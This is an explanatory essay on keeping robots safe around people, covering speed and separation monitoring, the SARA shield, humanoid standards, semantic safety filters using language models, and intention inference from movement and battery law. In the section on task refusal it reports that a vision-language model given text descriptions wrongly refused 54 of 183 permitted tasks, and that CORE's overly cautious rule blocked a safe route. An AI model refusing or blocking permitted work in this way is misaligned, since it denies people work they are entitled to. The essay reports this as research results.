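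A moving safety space depends on detecting where people are. Vu calls speed and separation monitoring "fundamentally a perception problem", and describes how Veo's system handles gaps in what its cameras detect. The system sorts space into empty, occupied and unknown. Space counts as empty only if a sensor can detect something behind it. Dark clothing may return no signal, and the robot can block a camera's view of someone's arm, so the system treats unknown space as if a person were in it. This makes the robot stop more often than it needs to, but the system doesn't let it move just because the sensors failed to detect someone.

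More recent systems use machine learning to locate people more precisely. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes one that raises the robot's speed when every part of every person is far enough away. The system still only has to locate people's bodies, without working out what anyone is doing.

### Checking a movement before making it

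Zones and distance formulas treat the robot as a single point or a fixed region. Checking the exact movement the robot is about to make is more precise. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Jakob Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, does this with software called SARA shield. The software sits between the robot and whatever program chooses its actions, so that program can be a learned one that nobody fully understands.

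The shield repeats the same check about 167 times a second:

1. It plans the next small step of the movement, followed by a full braking manoeuvre along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during that time, and all the space each part of the person's body could occupy.
3. If the two don't overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot takes the step only if it would be moving gently enough at contact.
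4. If the check fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

If the robot starts at rest, it always has a verified way to stop. Thumm and colleagues use this to prove that the robot stays within its limits indefinitely, given their assumptions.

The shield allows for each body part moving in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, and for the known error and delay of the sensors. Unlike systems that predict what a worker intends, it does not rely on a prediction of where the person is going.

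The shield treats a contact as clamped, and applies the stricter limit, unless it can rule clamping out. It can do so if the gap between the arm and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. Thumm and colleagues use body measurements that only one person in twenty exceeds, and add thicknesses together when two body parts could be trapped at once, such as one hand on top of the other.

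The limit is on kinetic energy, and it depends on the shape of whatever would hit the person. For a clamped hand, it is 0.49 joules for a blunt surface but only 0.02 joules for an edge. If the arm's effective mass is 4.26 kilograms, as it was in one experiment, those limits correspond to speeds of about 0.48 and 0.10 metres per second. If the hand is free to move, the limit for an edge rises to 0.375 joules, or 0.42 metres per second at the same mass. The shield therefore depends on someone specifying which tool is attached.

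The energy limits are a bit uneven. They allow a wedge to hit a free hand with 2 joules, four times as much as a blunt surface. This is presumably because the blunt limits come from ISO's cautious figures, while the wedge limit comes from skin-damage experiments on a substitute for human skin.

To find out how much work the robot could still do, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, including stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling a robot module. The robot stood still during the recordings. They then simulated how far it would have moved along its planned path under different safety rules, compared with no rule.

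| Safety rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, with contact types | 92.6% |

These figures are for a blunt tool, but the shield did almost as well with sharp ones. The fixed zone did badly partly because the tasks kept people within the robot's reach almost constantly. Zones make more sense where people come by only occasionally. The third and fourth rows show most clearly why the type of rule matters. Even a very precise rule against contact reduced the robot's progress by about 40%, and much of the improvement came from allowing slow contact. In a test with a real robot working beside a person, the shield reached 93.7% and the rule against contact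 55.9%, so the simulation doesn't seem to have been misleading.

Thumm and colleagues also tested whether the robot stayed within its limits. They had it press a measuring device with four tool shapes, at settings for five body parts, five times each. None of the 100 readings exceeded the relevant force limit. The robot also hit pendulums weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, to imitate body parts that are free to move, and never gave them more energy than the limit allowed. These results support the part of the system that limits energy, but they don't test the tracking, because in the pressing tests the experimenters entered the person's position by hand.

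The guarantee also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact, which excludes many cases. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, swung at 1.6 metres per second, carries about 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 joules allowed, even if the robot is standing still. People hurt themselves on furniture in the same way, and it would be unreasonable to expect a robot to prevent this, although a stationary robot might be holding a knife.

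### When stopping is not safe

All of these methods rely on stopping the robot. Vu states the premise: "a stationary robot is assumed to be safe". Stopping is also part of SARA shield's proof, since every verified movement ends with the robot at rest.

A stopped robot can still hurt someone it has trapped. If a gripper closes on a worker's fingers and then stops, its speed, kinetic energy and remaining travel are all zero, yet its motor or spring may keep squeezing. Thumm and colleagues designed the shield to limit the first impact and used a separate system to handle sustained pressing. In their tests, a force sensor on the arm triggered that system within a tenth of a second. To free the hand, the robot or a person has to move something, and a rule that forbids movement near people can prevent this.

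Releasing the grip isn't always right either. A gripper that opens whenever it loses power will free a trapped finger, but it could also drop a car battery on someone's foot. One that stays closed will hold the battery but keep the finger trapped. A designer can choose the better default for a known job, but a robot that handles many different objects would have to identify what it was holding and detect whether part of a person was also in its grip.

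Robots that balance have a more basic problem, because cutting their power can make them fall. A humanoid on two legs stays up only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 410 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but about 0.4% of it would reach SARA shield's limit of 1.6 joules for a blunt blow to the chest.

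A falling robot also covers more ground than a braking arm. Suppose a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power while standing still and takes a second to topple. Including a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking towards it could cover 1.76 metres before it landed, and the robot could reach up to 1.7 metres from its feet. The separation distance would have to be about 3.5 metres, roughly four times the distance needed for the arm.

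The distance formula can still be used, because ISO 13855 counts the response time until the machine achieves "the intended risk reduction", not until it stands still. For a humanoid, that could mean sitting or kneeling down. If this took two seconds, plus the same reaction time, a person could walk about 3.4 metres before the robot was safe. The robot would also need power and working motors throughout the movement, so the designer could no longer rely on a switch that cuts them off.

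### Standards for humanoid robots

Existing standards don't cover this properly. In proposing a new standard, ISO explained that its standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, its standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM lists dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that current standards overlook. Research hasn't filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and gave less attention to standards, which lag behind the technology.

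The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Robotics*. The draft was out for committee consultation in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them.

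The draft covers only workplaces that restrict public access, and it excludes robots that a person steers remotely. A later part will cover fitting the robots into particular applications. Humanoids in homes would fall under the service robot standard, a revision of which was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026.

In September 2026, the American manufacturer Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without the barriers that earlier models needed, without waiting for the standard. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the company's claims that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Sitting down is a sensible answer to the falling problem, but the longer it takes, the more room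 the robot needs. Agility also says that its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but this is weak evidence for the new design because the earlier models worked behind barriers. Claims Journal itself describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American research agency, requested information about humanoid robots at work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no rules. One question is what tests or measures would show how safe these robots are under realistic working conditions. NIOSH is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

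China is moving faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write them by 2028. According to Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), also for Xinhua, the industry ministry invited comments in December 2026 on plans for a set of mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety. Another, on ethical design, would require a humanoid to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, a rule that can't be expressed as a limit on motion.

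## The case for reading the scene

A robot that lays a blanket over a running space heater can obey every limit described so far. It can move slowly, press on nobody and stay metres away from the nearest person. The fire starts later, when the robot may be standing still in another room. A rule that prevents the fire has to take into account that heaters get hot and blankets burn, which speed and force sensors don't measure.

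The blanket example comes from Sinha and colleagues, who argue that the safety of general-purpose robots depends heavily on what things are. Other researchers have applied this idea by building robots that use camera images to work out which movements to restrict.

### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. Engineers can use positions, speeds and forces to describe such states, including a collision, a fallen humanoid or a gripper pressing too hard. The definition is compact and general, and engineers have spent decades developing methods to keep robots out of unsafe states, often with proofs that the methods work.

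Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them. A robot shouldn't hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, however gently. A robot told to clean the kitchen shouldn't mix bleach with ammonia. To express the blueberry rule in terms of physical states, an engineer would need variables for "blueberry", "infant" and "likely to be eaten". Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define a set of states that covers all such concepts, and infeasible to list every such rule in advance.

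They don't think the two can be cleanly separated, because semantic mistakes have physical consequences and even avoiding a collision can require knowing what something is. Instead, they place mistakes on two axes: how much the judgment depends on context, and how long the mistake takes to cause harm. An arm swinging at someone's head is low on both, because it is dangerous almost anywhere and injures at once. The blanket is high on both, because it would be harmless on a bed and takes time to catch fire on a heater. The blueberry is high on context but low on delay, because an adult would just eat it but a child can choke within seconds.

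When harm depends on context, it is hard to plan for the worst case. Factory engineers can assume that a robot will hit a person's face, because a speed low enough for a face is also low enough for a hand. A robot carrying an unknown object has no comparable default. A cup of water shouldn't pass above a laptop, and a lit candle shouldn't pass below a balloon, so a robot that assumed the worst about everything would have to keep all objects apart.

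Delayed harm is an even bigger problem for motion limits. Slowing a robot down makes a collision less harmful, but a blanket is just as likely to catch fire if the robot puts it on a heater at a tenth of the speed.

### Control barrier functions

A robot whose software correctly identifies a dangerous region still needs a way to stay out of it. A common tool is the control barrier function, which turns a forbidden region into a limit on velocity.

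The engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero on the boundary of the forbidden region and negative inside it. The simplest choice is the distance to the boundary. At every moment, the robot's velocity must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ is zero. The left-hand side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, which is negative when the robot is approaching the boundary. The inequality therefore lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once the robot reaches the boundary.

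For example, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses distance for $h$ and sets $\alpha(h)=0.25h$, with time in seconds. A robot 2 metres from a wet patch of floor may then approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.25 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.05 at 20 centimetres. A robot that always approached as fast as the rule allowed would halve its distance every 2.8 seconds and never reach the patch.

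A program called a safety filter applies the inequality. It takes the command that the robot's ordinary controller would send to the motors and finds the closest command that satisfies the inequality. If the original command already satisfies it, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

The mathematics guarantees that a robot that starts outside the forbidden region stays outside, as long as the model of its movement is accurate and the robot can carry out the filtered command. But Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Semantic Safety* that even when $h$ is positive, there may be no command within the robot's physical limits that satisfies the inequality. The guarantee also takes the boundary as given, so it doesn't help if the boundary is in the wrong place.

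### A cup of water and a dry sponge

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that restricts the same robot arm differently depending on what it is holding. It gets from camera images to changed movement in four steps:

1. A camera that also measures depth records 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software picks out the objects in each image, combines the views into a cloud of three-dimensional points for each object, and labels each object from a standard list.
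2. The software sends the labels to a language model, GPT-4o, and asks about one pair of objects at a time. Is it unsafe to hold this object above that one, or under it, or around it? It repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It also asks whether the arm should be more cautious near each object, and whether it may rotate the one it is holding.
3. The software turns the answers into shapes. If a cup of water must not go above a laptop, it stretches the laptop's cloud of points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around it. That surface is the boundary where $h$ is zero.
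4. A person or a learned program commands the gripper to move. The filter, which runs 45 times a second, finds the closest joint velocities that keep the gripper outside the surface, avoid collisions and respect the arm's own limits.

An arm carrying a cup of water has to go around the laptop, approach it slowly and keep the cup upright, while an arm carrying a dry sponge can pass straight over the laptop and turn freely.

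The filter makes the arm more cautious by changing $\alpha$. In one demonstration with a cup of water near some books, Brunke and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $h^2$ for normal behaviour and $\frac{1}{4}h^2$ for caution, so at the same margin the cautious arm could approach only a quarter as fast. The rule about keeping the cup upright is a penalty, not a strict limit, because too many strict limits can leave the filter with no permitted command. The penalty still cut the median rotation speed by 75%.

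To test the filter, a person steered the arm along 40 paths with no filter, 40 with a filter that only prevented collisions and similar physical problems, and 40 with the semantic filter. The table shows, for some of these tests, how much of the time the arm was breaking at least one constraint.

| Nearby objects | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
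| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter worked perfectly with the sponge but was almost useless with the cup of water, although the books were the same. That is good evidence that avoiding collisions isn't enough. The zeros in the last column show that the filter tested there satisfied its constraints, but not that they were the right ones, because Brunke and colleagues counted violations of constraints that their own system had generated. In a separate test on more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones, but about 40% of those it proposed were wrong. Such unnecessary constraints make a robot slower and less useful, but not usually more dangerous.

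Wet books also don't count as harm under the machinery standard, which leaves out damage to property. A factory engineer could fairly object that many of these tests measure something other than harm. The candle is a better example because a fire can injure people. So is a kitchen test in which the filter stopped the arm from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove. The objection is weaker for robots in homes because, as Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, ISO's standard for personal care robots covers domestic animals and property where relevant.

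The filter has clear gaps. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* that the language model receives only labels, so it can't account for anything the labels omit. A camera image would supply some of the missing information but not all of it. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a dangerously hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. The semantic constraints also apply only to the gripper, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) warns that such constraints leave the wrist and forearm unguarded.

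Tsai and colleagues describe a problem that is harder to fix. A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it to the floor. A filter can prevent this only if its rules represent the connection between the lamp and the pitcher, and a list of relations such as "above" and "under" doesn't include that connection.

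### Rules from what the robot sees

Brunke and colleagues' system maps the scene before the arm starts work. Ravichandran and colleagues' system, CORE, is for mobile robots that enter buildings without a map or a list of local hazards, so it must generate its rules as the robot moves.

Suppose the robot's camera records a wet-floor sign in a corridor. CORE passes the image to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. The model's instructions describe general types of hazard, such as objects that indicate danger nearby, but don't list particular objects. The model outputs short expressions that mark the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, it can mark the space between them as closed, even if the robot would fit through.

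Another program finds the floor and the sign in the image, enlarges the outline of the sign and removes that area from the safe part of the floor. CORE then uses the depth measurements to place each pixel on a floor plan made of 20-centimetre squares. It treats a square as safe if at least half of its classifications of that square were safe. The robot's distance to the edge of the safe area is $h$, and the filter slows the robot as $h$ shrinks.

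Ravichandran and colleagues first tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. They designed six safe tasks and six hazardous ones. In the hazardous tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it somewhere unsafe, such as the wrong side of a line of cones or within a metre of a working forklift. The robot attempted each task five times. An attempt succeeded if the robot finished a safe task or avoided the hazard in a hazardous one.

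| System | Success on safe tasks | Success on hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules from a language model, written in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Collision avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

Collision avoidance's score of zero isn't surprising, because Ravichandran and colleagues chose hazards it couldn't deal with. Some of these, such as cutting across grass instead of following the pavement, also seem unlikely to hurt anyone. The comparison with rules written in advance is more useful. A language model wrote those rules from the same instructions about hazards, but without the images it could only produce generic rules that worked in obvious cases. Most of CORE's advantage therefore came from looking at the scene.

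Ravichandran and colleagues then ran 30 trials in a laboratory with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. CORE succeeded in 13 of the 15 safe trials and 13 of the 15 hazardous ones. Collision avoidance alone again succeeded in all of the safe trials and none of the hazardous ones.

In one of CORE's four failures, an overly cautious rule blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE either misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. The filter never failed to enforce a correct boundary. The simulated trials showed the same pattern. In one hospital run, the vision-language model listed a trash can and a table but missed a wet-floor sign visible in the image, so the filter had no boundary to enforce. CORE used Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model that is now old, and a current one might well have detected the sign.

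Another difficulty is that the vision-language model is slow. It took 4.4 seconds on average to produce its rules, while the filter took 0.04 seconds. At 0.35 metres per second, the top speed that Ravichandran and colleagues assume in their safety calculation, the robot travels about 1.5 metres while it waits for new rules.

They calculate that the robot should complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe area, but this seems a little optimistic. The calculation gives the robot 4 metres to detect a hazard, or about 11 seconds at top speed, and assumes a delay of about 3 seconds, which allows three complete looks at the hazard. With the measured delay of 4.4 seconds, the robot would get only two.

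Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also object that CORE sets the same boundaries in a given scene whatever the robot's task. That may be acceptable for a robot that only walks around, but an arm using CORE would have to treat the sponge and the cup of water alike.

### Distances learned from people

A boundary divides space into safe and unsafe, but people usually treat risk as a matter of degree. They might carry a cup of water past a laptop at arm's length without thinking about it, and take more care as the cup gets closer. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) try to learn how this care varies with distance by combining videos of careful people with the general knowledge in a language model.

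Chen and colleagues recorded seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person moving one object safely around another. The videos show how close people bring objects to one another when they are being careful. Software tracked the distance between the two objects and calculated how much of the time they were within 10 centimetres, 20 centimetres and so on. A small neural network then learned to predict these proportions from the appearance of the two objects, so it could also make predictions for similar objects that weren't in the videos.

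Seven videos can't cover many combinations, so Chen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to list common objects in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages. It then rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe) and gave a reason for each, such as spillage or fire. These ratings provide a prior, an estimate of how safe a pair is before considering the videos.

Let $F(d)$ be the share of the time that the objects in the videos were within distance $d$ of each other, and let $P$ be the prior probability that the pair is safe. Chen and colleagues combine them into a score that they call viability, where a higher score means lower risk:

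$$v(d)=F(d)\left[1-e^{-0.5d}(1-P)\right]$$

The exponential term makes a bad rating matter less as the distance in metres increases. Without it, a pair with a prior of zero would count as unsafe even at opposite ends of a room.

For example, suppose $P$ is 0.4 for a cup of water and a laptop, and careful people keep the two within 20 centimetres of each other 10% of the time and within 40 centimetres 60% of the time. Viability is then about 0.05 at 20 centimetres and 0.31 at 40. Chen and colleagues' robot uses the distance at which viability reaches 0.1, which would be about 25 centimetres here if $F$ rises evenly. It surrounds the laptop with a buffer of that radius, and an ordinary path planner steers around the buffer.

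Sixteen experiments compared the resulting paths with those of two learned robot programs and a human operator. The programs had been trained on about 30 careful demonstrations. Fourteen people rated every path for riskiness, giving 224 ratings for each method.

| Method | Best possible rating | One of the best two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk field | 134 | 196 |
| Human operator | 62 | 191 |
| Diffusion policy (learned program) | 14 | 29 |
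| GR00T (learned program) | 13 | 31 |

The risk field clearly beat the learned programs. It also got more than twice as many top ratings as the human operator, but the gap almost disappears when the second-best rating is included. The ratings are opinions about how risky a path looks, and they may not match how often it would lead to an accident.

Nobody has to do anything dangerous, such as wave a knife at someone, to produce training data for this method. But the model can't learn how close objects would come if people weren't being careful. Calculating the probability properly would require this information, so Chen and colleagues assume that it is the same for every pair of objects. If someone in a video kept two objects apart only because the table was crowded, the model would treat the gap as a sign of danger.

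### Hazards that develop over time

The methods so far mostly respond to where objects are now, but Kim and colleagues use a vision-language model to predict how a scene will change. In one of their simulations, a light fixture hangs loosely from the ceiling above a clear corridor. The model identifies the fixture as loose and estimates when it might fall, which in one recorded output was any time in the next eight seconds. The system calculates where the fixture would land and checks whether the robot could still brake in time. If it will soon be too late to brake, the filter slows the robot down.

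In one trial, the robot began braking almost three seconds before the fixture came off, waited, and then walked around the debris. Without the prediction, it walked under the fixture and was hit. The full test also included a row of falling dominoes and a rolling ball that knocked over a stack of blocks. The robot avoided collisions in 149 of 150 runs, compared with 65 of 150 for a filter with the same braking manoeuvre that considered only where objects were at the time. Stopping counted as success even if the robot never reached its goal. The system needs a list of objects to watch, and it doesn't cover anything the robot itself knocks over.

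The object a robot is carrying sometimes affects how it can stop. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. A gentler stop that allowed for the liquid's movement took 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt of the water from 22.3 to 5.3 degrees. In the extra 0.14 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 22 centimetres. A separation distance that is right for an empty cup is therefore too short for a full one if the robot must stop without spilling.

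### Who sets the limit

A defender of motion limits can accept almost all of this evidence, because each method still works by limiting motion. Brunke and colleagues' filter changes joint velocities, CORE slows a robot near a boundary, and Chen and colleagues' planner keeps an object outside a radius. Anyone can check whether the robot obeys these limits. CORE's trials with Spot also support the defender's position, since every failure came from deciding where the limits should go, not from enforcing them.

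Factory integrators already choose limits by looking at the scene. An engineer inspects the workplace and sets the limits in advance. With CORE, a vision-language model sets them while the robot is moving, based on what the camera can see. On this view, the dispute is over who sets the limits and from what information.

This reply is mostly right, but anyone who makes it concedes that the right limit depends on whether the robot is holding water or a sponge. Choosing whether an engineer or the model sets the limit also involves a trade-off. An integrator can measure a fixed limit before anyone goes near the robot, whereas CORE sets its limits only once the robot is already moving. But engineers won't inspect every kitchen each time an object in it is moved.

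Some hazards are also difficult to express as limits on motion. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues distinguish tasks that a robot can do safely by taking a different path from tasks that it should refuse. A robot can carry coffee around a laptop, but putting a metal cup in a microwave creates a fire hazard whatever path the arm takes. In their system, a vision-language model first decides whether to refuse the task. If it accepts, it lists pairs of objects and the positions to avoid, and the arm steers around those positions.

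In simulation, the system refused all 96 requests it should have refused and none of the 183 others. Given a written description of the scene instead of an image, the same model wrongly refused 54 of the 183. In scenes where a different path could avoid the hazard, the arm finished the task safely about 66% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary obstacle avoidance.

A defender could describe some refusals as limits too. Brunke and colleagues' filter kept a metal cup out of a microwave by treating the microwave's interior as a forbidden region. Forbidden regions work less well for hazards that grow with the length of exposure or depend on what happened earlier, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave to future work. They are also not enough when the task requires the robot to touch the dangerous object, as *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* acknowledges.

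Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' system refused a request to pour soap into a mug so that the user could drink from it. The same movement with the same soap and mug would have been fine if the user had wanted to wash the mug. An image of the scene doesn't show the user's purpose, so the robot also needs to know it.

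## The case for inferring purpose and intention

Many contacts between people raise the same problem as the soap and the mug. A shove can be an assault, part of a rugby match, an accident on a crowded train or an attempt to get someone out of the way of a car. A robot could measure the shove precisely and identify everything nearby without determining what the person was trying to do, which on this view is often the most important fact.

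Courts have had to classify physical contact this way for much longer than engineers have. The law of battery is the most developed version of the idea, though it supports a slightly different conclusion from the one people usually draw.

### The law of battery

In American civil law, battery means, roughly, intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without their consent. In *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*, Simons and Cardi (2018) explain that a person intends a contact if they want it to happen or know with substantial certainty that it will. The two law professors drafted the current summary of these rules for the American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries many courts rely on. Lawyers disagree about whether the person must also intend the contact to be harmful or offensive. Moore (2012) calls this stricter requirement "dual intent", as opposed to "single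 intent", which requires only the intent to make contact.

Open Casebook's *Vosburg v. Putney* reproduces an 1891 decision from Wisconsin about a kick in a classroom. An eleven-year-old boy kicked a fourteen-year-old classmate just below the knee, and the leg became inflamed. The jury found that he hadn't meant to do any harm. The judges thought he could be liable anyway, because the teacher had already called the class to order and kicking a classmate was therefore unlawful. If the boys had been playing their usual games in the playground, the judges would have hesitated to hold him liable, since children who play there implicitly accept some rough contact. (They still ordered a new trial, because a doctor had blamed the kick without taking account of an earlier wound near the same knee.)

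*Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, concerned whether a surgeon had permission to operate. A woman agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. Justice Brown accepted that the operation was skilful and generally beneficial, but held that it was still a battery if she hadn't consented and no emergency excused it, both of which a jury would have to decide. He added that any damages should take the benefit into account, which resembles the counterfactual sense of harm.

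Purpose matters most in a set of examples from ALI's *Battery* (2015), a draft section on offensive contact. A man on the subway deliberately touches the breast of a woman he doesn't know, and is liable. A three-year-old in his mother's arms does the same and is not liable, because the contact has no sexual purpose. A man who meant to tap the woman on the shoulder, but touched her breast because the train lurched, shouldn't be liable either. (The final volume, which ALI announced in *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026), may word some of this differently.)

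The draft includes movement among the facts a jury should consider. It lists the force of a contact and whether it was repeated, along with the setting, the relationship between the people and the motives of whoever made the contact. For example, a firm handshake is fine, but squeezing someone's hand as hard as possible is not.

These cases only partly support the argument for inferring purpose. Purpose distinguishes the man on the subway from the child, but the boy in the classroom could have had the same purpose in the playground, and the surgeon was trying to help. A robot that knew everyone's intentions would still misjudge the ear operation unless it also knew what the patient had agreed to. Consent is also specific to the act. In ALI's examples, a person who agrees to a hug hasn't agreed to a tackle, and a patient who agrees to one incision hasn't agreed to an unrelated one.

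A safety engineer could reply that battery isn't mainly about injury. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* explains that people can often recover at least nominal damages for wrongs like battery without proving physical or emotional harm, because the rules also protect dignity and autonomy. This is a good reply for a factory, where the main worry is that a robot arm will crush someone. It is much weaker for a care robot that undresses and washes people, who have good reason to object to even a gentle touch they didn't agree to.

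### Jekyll and Hyde

A robot can infer purpose from movement alone only if different purposes produce different movements. The best-known argument against this is in *The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005), which responds to a theory about mirror neurons. These brain cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal do the same. Humans seem to have a similar system. According to the theory, an observer's brain silently rehearses the movements it sees, and the rehearsal reveals the intention behind them.

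In their version of the surgeon and the attacker, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde make the same cut in someone's body, Jekyll to heal and Hyde to hurt. An observer's brain rehearses the same movement in both cases, so she can't use the rehearsal to tell whether she is watching Jekyll or Hyde. She needs other evidence, such as the presence of an anaesthetist or what she already knows about the man.

Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, suggests that the observer first forms an idea of the person's intention and the mirror neurons then help to predict which movement will carry it out, which reverses the order the theory proposes. He also distinguishes a person's immediate goal, which he calls a "motor intention", from other mental states an observer might try to work out. Jekyll and Hyde have the same motor intention, to make a particular cut, but want different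 things from it.

Supporters of mirror neurons often treat *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* as evidence for their side, but its results fit Jacob's account at least as well. In this brain-imaging experiment, 23 people watched a hand grasp an object with no background, or in a setting that suggested either drinking or cleaning up. Brain areas associated with mirror neurons were more active when there was a setting. The researchers concluded that these areas help people understand intentions. But the setting had already given viewers a good idea of the intention, so the extra activity could have come from predicting what the hand would do next.

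### Grasping a bottle to pour or to drink

The usual reply to the Jekyll and Hyde example is that people rarely make exactly the same movement for different reasons. *The visible face of intention* cites an early experiment in which people picked up a disk either to throw it or to fit it carefully into place. When reaching for the same disk, they spent longer slowing their hand down if they were going to fit it than if they were going to throw it.

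Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) measured such differences in more detail in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*. They asked 17 people to grasp a bottle of water, either to pour some into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. Everyone started from the same position, and nine infrared cameras tracked 20 reflective markers on each person's right hand 100 times a second. Cavallo and colleagues calculated 16 features for each of 512 movements, including the speed and height of the wrist, the gap between thumb and finger, and the angle of the back of the hand. They took each feature at ten points during the reach and ignored everything after the grasp.

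Cavallo and colleagues then fitted a statistical classifier to find the combination of features that best separated pouring from drinking. It correctly identified the intention behind 92.3% of the movements they had left out of the fitting, so the movements contained a lot of information about what the person was going to do next.

Human viewers had much more trouble using that information. They watched videos about a second long that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, then judged whether the person meant to pour or drink. The first group saw the 100 most typical movements and scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They relied heavily on the height of the wrist late in the reach, and tended to answer "pour" when it was low. A second group saw half of all the recorded movements, including less typical ones, and did no better than chance. In a third experiment,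 Cavallo and colleagues used a model of the first group's answers to pick 100 new movements that people should find easy to classify, and accuracy rose again.

*Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* later tested the same two intentions and found somewhat higher accuracy, again close to what a model had predicted for the movements shown. But results from other laboratories are mixed. Cavallo and colleagues cite one study in which viewers could tell whether someone was grasping an object to cooperate or to compete, and another in which they couldn't tell whether someone was going to eat an object or put it down.

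Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, tried to make the task more like ordinary life. They filmed four actors from across a table, as a dinner companion would see them, picking up one of four cups either to drink from it or to move it. The actors wore hats that hid their eyes so viewers couldn't follow their gaze. Thirty people judged the 64 videos in a laboratory. The researchers then published their plan for a larger online test before running it with 50 new people, whom they told to pay attention to the arm and hand.

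| Who judged | Movements | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Cavallo and colleagues | Recorded hand positions | 92.3% |
| Viewers, Cavallo and colleagues | 256 movements, half of those recorded | 51.9% |
| Viewers, Cavallo and colleagues | 100 that a model predicted would be easy | 67.7% |
| Viewers, *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* | Drinking and pouring grasps | 74% and 73% |
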